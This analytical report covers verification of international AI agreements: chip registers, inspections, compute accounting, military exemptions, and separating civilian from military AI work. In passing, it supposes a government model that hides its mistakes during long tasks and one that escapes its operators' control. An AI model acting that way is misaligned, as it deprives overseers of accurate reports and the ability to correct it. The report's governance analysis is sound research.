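A chip register works like the nuclear inventories that states give to the IAEA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, describes one in detail. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would list every group of chips that together are more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, with its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

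Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think states could start such visits almost immediately because the visits require access more than new technology. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because few companies make the chips, whereas a training run can be spread over many small sites.

At a classified site, inspectors could count racks and read serial numbers with the screens switched off. The visit would still show a rival where the host's military computers are, and the way the chips are connected might reveal their purpose. The host would probably be much more willing to disclose its total number of chips than the site's floor plan.

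*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several methods that require no permission from the state being monitored, namely satellite and infrared images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It also describes how a state might defeat these methods by putting a data centre underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or building inside a power plant, where heavy electricity use looks normal.

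The draft treaty's notes suggest that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. According to the notes, it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and they would likely have serious difficulty below 100. A site with 5,000 chips falls between the sizes they could probably find and those they might miss.

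### Checking the work

Network monitoring uses devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. To cover all of this traffic, the devices would have to sit between individual chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Inspectors also need the key to check any traffic that is encrypted.

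A foreign device on a cable could also be used for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple design, take some of the devices apart and physically limit what the devices can transmit. Those measures might satisfy a commercial cloud company, but the Pentagon would almost certainly refuse to let a device designed partly in China read traffic on a Secret network. China's armed forces would likewise refuse a device designed partly in the United States.

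Inspectors can check that declared work is genuine by repeating some of it. The developer saves snapshots during training, and the inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on a machine that both sides trust. If the results roughly match, the declared training probably happened. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machine's chips. The host would control the room, block radio signals and check that only a small, agreed amount of information left. This resembles the information barriers that Russian and American scientists designed for inspecting plutonium.

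A skilled cheat may be able to construct false records that pass when inspectors re-run samples, so inspectors need further tests. Re-running samples also can't detect work the developer never declared. Military models add another problem, because someone would have to load secret weights and data into a machine that foreigners built. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" even without that complication.

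Features built into chips could give the most complete evidence. One, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved software, which could sign a record of every job. Another, confidential computing, provides the kind of secure enclave that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried in small tests.

Current chips are probably not secure enough for this. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had certified to a high standard. Intel reported 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A foreign inspector also has to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and China would have little reason to believe a record about an American data centre signed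 by an American chip.

The same weakness affects remote location checks. As MIRI's *Summary* of the earlier study explains, a chip can exchange signals with several distant servers, and the delays show roughly where it is. But a well-equipped state could extract the chip's secret key and use it to fake its replies from somewhere else.

Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising for secret sites. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a user's question requires very little. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could serve users but not usefully join a larger training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and keep watching them, but would not need to see any code. However, a military would have to accept slower connections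 than it might want, and 128 chips can do a fair amount of training on their own.

### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, but are unsure how well these would work against a state that chose its staff carefully.

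One of their ideas is to make contact with inspectors routine. The host would send relevant employees, in turn, to a building that the inspectors had secured. Because they would all go, the host could not tell which of them had reported something. The inspectors would ask only about narrow, agreed subjects so that employees would not give away unrelated secrets.

Staff on a classified network could answer questions only if the agreement authorised it, perhaps for a few fixed questions, such as whether any training job at the site had lasted more than a week. Most secret projects also use fewer people, and governments vet them for loyalty. As AI systems do more of the programming, there will probably be even fewer potential witnesses. A rival may learn more from its own spies, but it could not easily show their evidence to anyone else.

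### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting compares the computing power that a site could have delivered with the work it declares. At an exempt site there is no declared work to subtract, so everything the chips could have done counts as potentially hidden:

hidden operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose that a country keeps 5,000 chips in an exempt military block, that each could perform 10^15 operations per second, and that they run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

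5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

That falls between the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the American states' threshold of 10^26. Reaching 10^26 in the same 90 days would take about 32,000 chips drawing some 45 megawatts, which is much harder to conceal than the smaller block's 7 megawatts.

Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed, but that speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Utilisation is the most uncertain input. Baker and colleagues note that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and about 50% is already common in training. An inspector who wants a safe upper limit should therefore assume more than 40%. At 90%, the block could have done 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

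At an open site, inspectors can subtract the declared work from the total chip-hours available. Suppose 10,000 similar chips run for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and the developer declares a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. At 50% utilisation, that run should have taken about 16.7 million chip-hours. This leaves nearly 5 million chip-hours unaccounted for, equivalent to about 2,300 chips running for the full 90 days.

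The developer may have used the unaccounted-for chip-hours for a secret job, or it may have run its software inefficiently. At 39% utilisation, the declared run would have taken all 21.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose measuring power use and other physical signs more closely, and helping inefficient developers to improve. This help would resolve some cases where the developer is honest, but it would also mean giving a rival technical advice.

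Small measurement errors add up across many chips. If a country has 95,000 chips at open sites and inspectors can account for 95% of their time, the remaining 5% is equivalent to another 4,750 unmonitored chips. Together with the exempt military block, the country could have secretly used the equivalent of nearly 10,000 chips and performed about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Better measurement at the open sites would help almost as much as shrinking the exempt block.

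How large an unverified remainder to accept is a political question as well as a technical one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither government based its number on seismology, and they failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

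### A cap on exempt computing power

Given this calculation, countries could agree that each may keep a set amount of computing power closed to inspectors if it opens the rest. Inspectors would count the exempt chips and perhaps check their connections, but would not ask what the chips were doing. In the example, a cap of 5,000 chips would assure a rival that no exempt site had produced a 10^26 model within 90 days.

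The details of the cap would matter:

- It would have to cover the whole country. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips could train one model together, and seven such blocks could reach 10^26 in the 90 days.
- It would need a standard unit, such as the H100-equivalent in MIRI's draft treaty, or a country could keep the same number of chips and replace them with faster ones.
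- It would need to take time into account. Left alone for about 19 months, the original 5,000 chips would also reach 10^26.

Progress in training methods would weaken the cap even if nobody cheated. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the 90-day run in the example would achieve as much as about 1.4 × 10^26 operations do today. The cap would have to fall by two-thirds a year to keep secret models at the same level, and no military is likely to promise that in advance. Baker and colleagues accept that such limits cannot hold forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

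A cap also depends on knowing the country's total, so sales and production records are as important as visits to the military site.

### Why the cap misses further training

A cap on exempt computing power limits the training of new base models, but a rival may worry more about a commercial model that the military has adapted in secret.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, but it sets a lower limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models. The exempt block of 5,000 chips would pass that lower limit in about 14 hours. To keep the block below it for 90 days, the cap would have to be about 32 chips, a thousandth of the 32,000 needed to train a model with 10^26 operations. But training a model to refuse fewer requests might take much less than 10^23 operations.

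Splitting the block into isolated groups would not solve this, because each group of 128 chips could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, several times the draft treaty's limit. But isolation would prevent the groups from combining to train a much larger model.

A cap on computing power does not show how a military model will behave. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts such models with missiles. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 had the same first stage, but only the SS-20 was banned, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure whether a model would escalate a conflict or disobey an order. The article suggests measuring how much computing each country uses for military AI. This is a sensible first step, but it would not distinguish a reliable model from a dangerous one.

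Daley adds that newer models can do more when they spend longer reasoning about a question, without any new training. A military could therefore use an exempt block to gain considerable new ability just by running a commercial model on more chips.

### How proposed agreements treat military projects

MIRI's draft treaty has no military exemption in its articles on training and chips. The articles bind each country and every "entity within its jurisdiction", so an army's data centre would have to follow the same rules as a company's. For any training run above 10^22 operations, the country would report the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The block of 5,000 chips could complete a run of that size in under 90 minutes.

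The draft treaty addresses secrecy by barring inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and the notes mention classified information among the things the access rules should protect. The treaty's technical body could also allow exceptions for activities its director considers safe. Either the United States or China could veto such an exception, so neither could rely on getting one for its own military.

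Enforcing this at a secret site would be harder than the wording suggests. Article III requires the treaty's Executive Council to approve challenge inspections. The council acts by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. On that article's wording alone, either country could block an inspection of its own base. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single state can stop a challenge inspection.

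The draft is consistent with MIRI's belief that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. If that is right, a military exemption would not be justified, because an army's model would be as dangerous as a company's. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments yet lack the political will for such a treaty. Governments would probably find complete coverage of military sites one of the hardest parts to accept.

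Daley's proposal is less demanding. Under his hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, both countries could keep developing AI but would have to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong. The aim is early warning, which governments might find easier to accept than a ban.

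He adds that military work makes even this difficult, because the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Records meant to show that a run stayed below a threshold could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites support national security. The inspected country might then supply less data, which would leave more doubt. Opponents of the agreement at home could use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of spying.

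Daley's main remedy is to design each check to give inspectors only the answer they need, and to let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state. The cap on exempt computing power would give a rival much less to analyse than regular reports on a military site's activity, because the figure for the site is a single total that changes slowly.

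In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper, Finke (2026) considers when a limit on training should loosen or end. Finke treats military AI as one of several risks that governments may want to reduce. The paper recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing more powerful AI safely. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice.

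Finke chose a four-month notice period partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Exempt military sites would weaken this reasoning. A country that already had 5,000 chips on a classified network could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations during the notice period without building anything. Negotiators should therefore set the permitted size of the exempt block and the length of the notice period together.

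Harack and colleagues are relatively optimistic about data centres because of special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified centre for confidential calculations. For mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, they expect detailed rules to face "severe political challenges". A drone can move, and no army wants a rival to examine its software. The data centre where the drone's model was trained stays in one place, so it is at least possible to count the chips there.

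Of these approaches, early warning combined with a capped exemption seems most likely to win support from both militaries. Both could still adapt commercial models in secret, so it would do little about their misuse. But it could make a secret race to build a much larger model easier to notice.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios and Reuters. In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The channel and the talks could help in a crisis, but they set no limits on training for inspectors to verify.

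Talks could still prepare for verification before either government accepts a limit. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He wants AI specialists to work in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises. American and Chinese engineers could each try to detect a hidden training run at one of their own civilian data centres, then compare how much they missed and how much unrelated information their instruments revealed.

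## How separating civilian and military work changes trust and incentives

Monitoring exercises at civilian data centres would prove little if nobody could tell which parts of a developer were civilian. Separation means keeping civilian and national-security work apart by contract, staff, network, model, company or site. India wrote its own list separating its civilian reactors from its military ones, and Biopreparat hid a weapons programme behind a civilian label. Even if an AI developer were more honest, stricter separation would make some things harder to check.

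### From separate contracts to a state laboratory

The table lists kinds of separation roughly from weakest to strongest, and developers can combine several. Its entries are judgements based on how companies build and deliver models, and on the assumption that an assessor has full access to the civilian side and none to the secret side.

| What is separate | What the assessor could verify | What still crosses the line |
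|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The terms civilian customers get | The base model, research findings, people and chips |
| Staff | Who builds the public products, and what they work on | The base model, findings and chips; people who change teams |
| Networks | Activity on the civilian network, and which models leave it | Copies of models and code; people and what they know |
| Models | The public model's training and tests from start to finish | Research methods and people; possibly chips, before secret data arrives |
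| Subsidiaries | The parent's accounts, staff and dealings with the subsidiary | Whatever the parent licenses or lends, often the base model |
| A state-run laboratory | Nearly everything the company does | Published research, people the laboratory hires, chips it buys and models it licenses |

If a developer separates civilian and military work only by contract, the same engineers can still serve both customers on the same chips. Creating a separate company may change little except which legal entity signs the contract. OpenAI signed its 2025 Pentagon contract through its subsidiary OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and Google has a subsidiary called Google Public Sector. Both presumably supply versions of their parent company's models.

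Secrecy rules already require separate networks for classified work, which creates a useful checkpoint. Files can move onto a classified network more easily than off it, because anything leaving needs a security review. An assessor on the civilian side could record a fingerprint of every model that moves onto the classified network, using a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The assessor would then know which model the military started from, though not what it did with the model.

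Separating the models themselves means training one for the military from scratch. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that this would be more secure, because nobody can fully trace the data and human labour behind a commercial model, which gives adversaries more ways to attack a military system built on it. This is a serious argument when the system selects targets. However, the people able to train a separate military model would probably come from the commercial developers and bring their methods with them.

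Even a state-run laboratory may use a commercial base model. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) lists the US national laboratories' use of OpenAI models among the ways AI is, or may be, entering American nuclear forces.

### Lessons from foreign-owned contractors

The United States has long experience of walling off part of a company, because foreign firms own some of its defence contractors. Suppose that a British company buys an American firm with top-secret contracts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the buyer can own the firm but must accept limits on its control. The standard arrangements appear in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, published by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors:

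- If a foreign shareholder has too few votes for a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. The board certifies that the shareholder cannot get at classified information.
- If the shareholder has a board seat but not control, the firm signs a security control agreement and appoints at least one outside director, a US citizen with a clearance.
- If the foreign owner has control, it can sign a special security agreement. It keeps one or two directors and a direct say in the business, alongside three cleared outside directors. Access to top-secret material may then need an official finding that it is consistent with the national interest.
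- Under a proxy agreement, the owner gives its votes to three cleared US citizens with no previous ties to either company. It keeps a veto over a few decisions, such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing, and the firm can compete for any classified contract.

Directors cannot watch every conversation between engineers, so the government also requires or can require detailed plans. A technology control plan sets out the badges, escorts and separate work areas that keep foreign employees and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see. An electronic communications plan lists the networks the firm shares with its parent. The firm and its parent generally cannot have the same address. Each year, a committee of cleared directors reports every breach to the government, including accidental ones. The agreements expire after five years.

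A developer could adapt this approach by putting its classified work in a subsidiary with independent directors, its own offices and a yearly report of breaches. The proxy agreement would be hard to copy in full because it requires the firm to be viable without its owner, and an AI subsidiary that received each new base model from its parent probably would not be. A special security agreement is more realistic because it allows the two companies to keep working together.

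The foreign-ownership rules mainly stop secrets from reaching the parent company. Someone assessing an AI developer also needs to know what the civilian developer provides to the subsidiary that does secret work. The closest existing document is the affiliated operations plan, which covers services that the firm and its parent provide to each other. An AI version could list every model transferred, every researcher lent and every block of chip time. Most entries would describe unclassified things, so an assessor could perhaps read them, though the government might classify the list as a whole.

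The yearly reports go to a security agency inside the Pentagon, and the Pentagon is also the customer. The agency is mainly concerned with whether secrets leak and has no particular reason to ask whether a government model is safe. For oversight to be independent, someone else would have to appoint at least one director and receive the list of transfers.

Companies find some of these rules burdensome. When the Information Security Oversight Office (2018) revised its regulation on contractors, most of the comments it received concerned the extra national-interest findings for firms with special security agreements. A proposal of 7 May 2026 would extend the foreign-ownership requirements to unclassified defence contracts above $5 million, according to ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide from a company that advises contractors. This could affect AI developers with investors from the Gulf states,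 although prototype agreements like those of 2025 generally fall outside the ordinary procurement rules.

### When relabelling pays

Separation creates a place where fewer people look, and so a temptation. Relabelling means calling civilian work military or classified so that a rule no longer applies to it. A developer that cared only about money would gain by relabelling when

C > S + pF

where C is the cost of complying with the civilian rules, S is the cost of the secret route, p is the chance of discovery and F is the penalty. Suppose that C = 20, S = 5 and F = 40. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Relabelling saves 15 and risks 40, so it pays unless p exceeds 15/40, or 0.375.

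A government could raise the penalty, but if the chance of discovery were only 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 150 to remove the gain. Existing fines are much smaller. If the units were millions of dollars, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation would not deter this developer even if discovery were certain, since 20 is greater than 5 + 1.

The alternative is to make the secret route equally demanding. If classified work had to pass checks costing 15, S would rise to 20 and the gain from relabelling would disappear even at p = 0. Checks costing 10 would still help, because a developer would then gain from relabelling only if p were below 0.125. This approach suits classified work, where discovery is unlikely and hard to make more likely. But equal cost does not guarantee equal protection, because a cleared supervisor could impose paperwork costing 15 without making any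 model safer.

The inequality leaves out a lot, including the fact that a developer cannot classify its own work. It needs an agency willing to do so, or just a military customer if the rule also exempts unclassified military work. An agency that wanted a model quickly might be willing.

Contractors have some power over labels, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires their staff to mark new documents that draw on existing secrets. A developer could mix a little classified material into a mostly civilian project and then treat the whole file as closed. To discourage this, the regulation directs staff to put small amounts of classified material in a separate addendum whenever possible. A model has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can separate a few secret documents from its weights.

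Secrecy also has a commercial cost, because a developer cannot easily sell a classified model to the public. Relabelling a finished chatbot as classified would therefore usually be foolish. Relabelling research and early testing is more plausible, because staff can carry useful lessons back to civilian work. A government contract might pay for the secret work, which would lower S or even make it negative.

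The model also omits some consequences of getting caught, which makes cheating look more attractive than it is. Besides paying a fine, a developer could lose customers and staff, and its executives might face prosecution. The model treats every case as deliberate, but a project to find software flaws, for example, could honestly serve both a bank and an army.

### Arguments for and against separation

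The best argument for separation is that it lets a developer open its civilian side completely. An assessor who may enter every building of a civilian company, question any employee and read every log can reach conclusions that would be impossible if a tenth of the rooms were closed. A separate civilian company could perhaps reach what Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3, the level at which auditors may examine any system or decision.

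Separation can also make responsibility clearer. If a government model escapes its operators' control, a separate subsidiary has named directors who approved the model's release. In a mixed company, the safety team may say that the model belonged to the government team, while the government team may say that it relied on the safety team's tests. Named directors help the public less if everything they know is classified, but a congressional committee would still know whom to question.

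A drawback of separation is that safety findings from classified work may not reach civilian researchers. Those researchers can send a warning to a classified network, but a finding made there can be shared with them only if an official agrees to release it. If military testers discover that a government model starts hiding its mistakes during long tasks, the public version may have the same flaw because it shares the base model. The classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration shows that useful knowledge can reach the civilian side, but that project was meant to improve civilian safety.

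The secret side also loses informal scrutiny. In a mixed company, a researcher who helped train the public model may notice when colleagues adapt it carelessly. Strict separation removes her from the project, and the foreign-ownership rules do not provide for a replacement with similar skills.

It is also difficult to prove that a boundary between civilian and military work holds. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing from the developer's files, and a researcher who changes teams still knows what she learned on the old one. Even if an assessor confirmed that the two sides had different badges, budgets and email servers, the same methods could have shaped both sets of models.

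Duplicating hardware to separate civilian and military work is expensive. Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing Nvidia H100s implies a price of about $30,000 per chip. At that price, a separate block of 5,000 chips would cost $150 million, three-quarters of the ceiling on one of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts. The 32,000 chips needed to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days would cost about $960 million. A developer could rent chips or train more slowly, but few developers would spend this much without a much larger contract.

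Another drawback of separating the models is that tests of the public model give outsiders almost no evidence about a military model trained from scratch. Separation makes the civilian company easier to describe, but for hazards such as theft and loss of control, the loss of evidence seems to outweigh that benefit.

A moderate form of separation seems better. The developer would keep separate networks and staff but use the same base model for civilian and military work, and the civilian assessor would have a record of each transfer between the two sides. Cleared officials would examine the adapted model to a standard at least as strict as the civilian one. This would not satisfy people who object on ethical grounds to the company doing any military work, but verification cannot settle that objection.

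### Who depends on whose money

A developer that needs government revenue has less freedom to keep a safeguard the government dislikes. This dependence is growing most clearly among military specialists. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. For developers of general models, the $200 million contract ceilings of 2025 are weak evidence of dependence, because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling.

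The Pentagon can also threaten revenue that does not come from the government. In February it tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and other developers will have noticed. Such a threat would affect a civilian parent company no matter how carefully it had separated its military subsidiary.

In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September or risk all their Pentagon business. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the instruction for now. Senior officials at the National Security Agency had argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. Staff were also testing whether Mythos could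 break into well-protected foreign networks.

A developer and the military depend on each other, at least while the military cannot easily replace the developer's model. If the developer moved its military work into a subsidiary, the civilian parent could refuse government requests more easily because it would have many customers. The subsidiary, which would control the safeguards on the government model, would find refusing much harder because the government would be its only customer.

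### Staff who cannot or will not do secret work

Security rules already limit which of a developer's employees can do classified work. Contractors must make every effort to keep people who are not US citizens out of jobs that may need classified access, with rare exceptions for people with unusual skills. They must also request only the clearances the work requires and may not build up a reserve of cleared employees. Many AI researchers are not US citizens, so the person who best understands a model's failures may be unable to examine its government version.

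Other employees object to the work itself. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. After those protests Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had since sought to join a union, partly to challenge the company's defence links.

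During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon, which she thought the company had rushed. These cases show that some staff care enough to protest or leave, but not how many do or whether separating civilian and military work would have kept them.

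Military work may also change research for people who never see classified material. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that classified funding can restrict publishing and international collaboration, and that military programmes may recruit civilian researchers without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. This is plausible, but their examples are mostly scenarios and they do not measure the effect.

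Separate teams would give employees a clearer choice about whether to do military work, which is fairer than letting them find out later that their work went into a weapon. But if everyone with doubts about military AI stayed on the civilian side, the classified side would lose the people most likely to question the removal of a safeguard or report a breach.

### How each government sees the other's companies

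American officials use the term "military-civil fusion" for the lack of separation between civilian and military work in China, where government policy is to use civilian companies, universities and research to modernise the armed forces. The Pentagon says the Chinese army obtains technology from organisations that "appear to be civilian entities" (quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, 2026).

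Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The June 2026 update added 65 entities and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* gives the new total as 188. Alibaba and Baidu both develop large AI models, and Baidu called the claim that it is a military company "totally baseless". A ban on the Pentagon signing or renewing contracts directly with listed companies took effect on 30 June 2026, and a ban on buying from them indirectly follows a year later.

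The grounds for listing a company can be broad. A Federal Register notice (2026) calls Qihoo 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, a contributor to military-civil fusion because of its affiliation with China's industry and state-security ministries. American officials also suspect developers not mainly known for government work. A senior State Department official said in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, according to Malay Mail (2026). This is an allegation by a rival government, with no estimate of how much of DeepSeek's work was military.

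By similar reasoning, Beijing could call OpenAI or Google a military company. Asia Times makes a similar comparison, setting the American accusations beside the Pentagon's own contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. One difference is that Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue. It is unknown whether Chinese officials find that reassuring, and the US government's threat to use the Defense Production Act may have impressed them more.

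What Chinese officials have said and done in public is easier to establish:

- On reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies' help to find weaknesses in Chinese power grids, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that the US government asks technology companies to "directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets". The ministry published her answer on 3 March as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).
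- On 11 March defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised "the unrestricted application of AI by the military" and raised the prospect of a world like that of the film *The Terminator*. He was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to companies' AI, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026).
- On 22 June China barred exports of dual-use goods to 10 American companies and barred government bodies from buying the American-made products of 46. The commerce ministry tied the export ban to the Pentagon's list, as Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants* (2026) reports.

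The June measures mostly hit conventional defence contractors, along with military AI and drone companies such as Anduril and Shield AI. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling Lists* considers the purchasing ban largely symbolic because China had already restricted most of the 46. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) notes that China did not extend the measures to broader categories of American company, but reads them as a warning that China could. The narrow scope might mean that China still distinguishes a weapons maker from a general technology company with a defence contract. It might equally mean that China wanted to avoid a bigger trade dispute, or had little to gain from banning services its government did not buy.

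Chinese academics have raised more technical concerns. In Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, the researcher Jiang Tianjiao says that current language models are not predictable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This view is close to Anthropic's case on weapons, but it is not an official position. Saalman finds that Chinese experts worry about AI weakening nuclear deterrence and speeding up arms races while China pursues similar technology. She also finds that the United States publishes far more official material than China on AI in nuclear forces. Chinese critics may therefore have more to quote about American plans, but that does not prove those plans are more dangerous.

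It is conjecture that separation would reduce this suspicion, because no leading developer has tried a strict version and no Chinese official appears to have asked for one. The theoretical case comes from Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *The GPT Dilemma* (2024). He asks how easily one state can distinguish another's civilian uses of a model from its military ones. This is easier when military deployments are more specialised and harder when civilian abilities spill over into military systems.

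Hickey also stresses the cost and speed of converting civilian technology to military use. A slow conversion gives a rival time to notice, but a trained model can be converted quickly and cheaply. A rival would therefore have reason to focus on the models and chips the government could use in a crisis, rather than on the company's structure. Washington already treats Chinese companies roughly this way. It would be odd to expect Beijing to accept an American subsidiary's independent board as proof when the Pentagon gives so little weight to Baidu's denial.

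Military researchers can also use a foreign company's model without a contract. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Separating those companies' civilian and Pentagon work would not have prevented this, because the researchers needed only public access to the models' answers.
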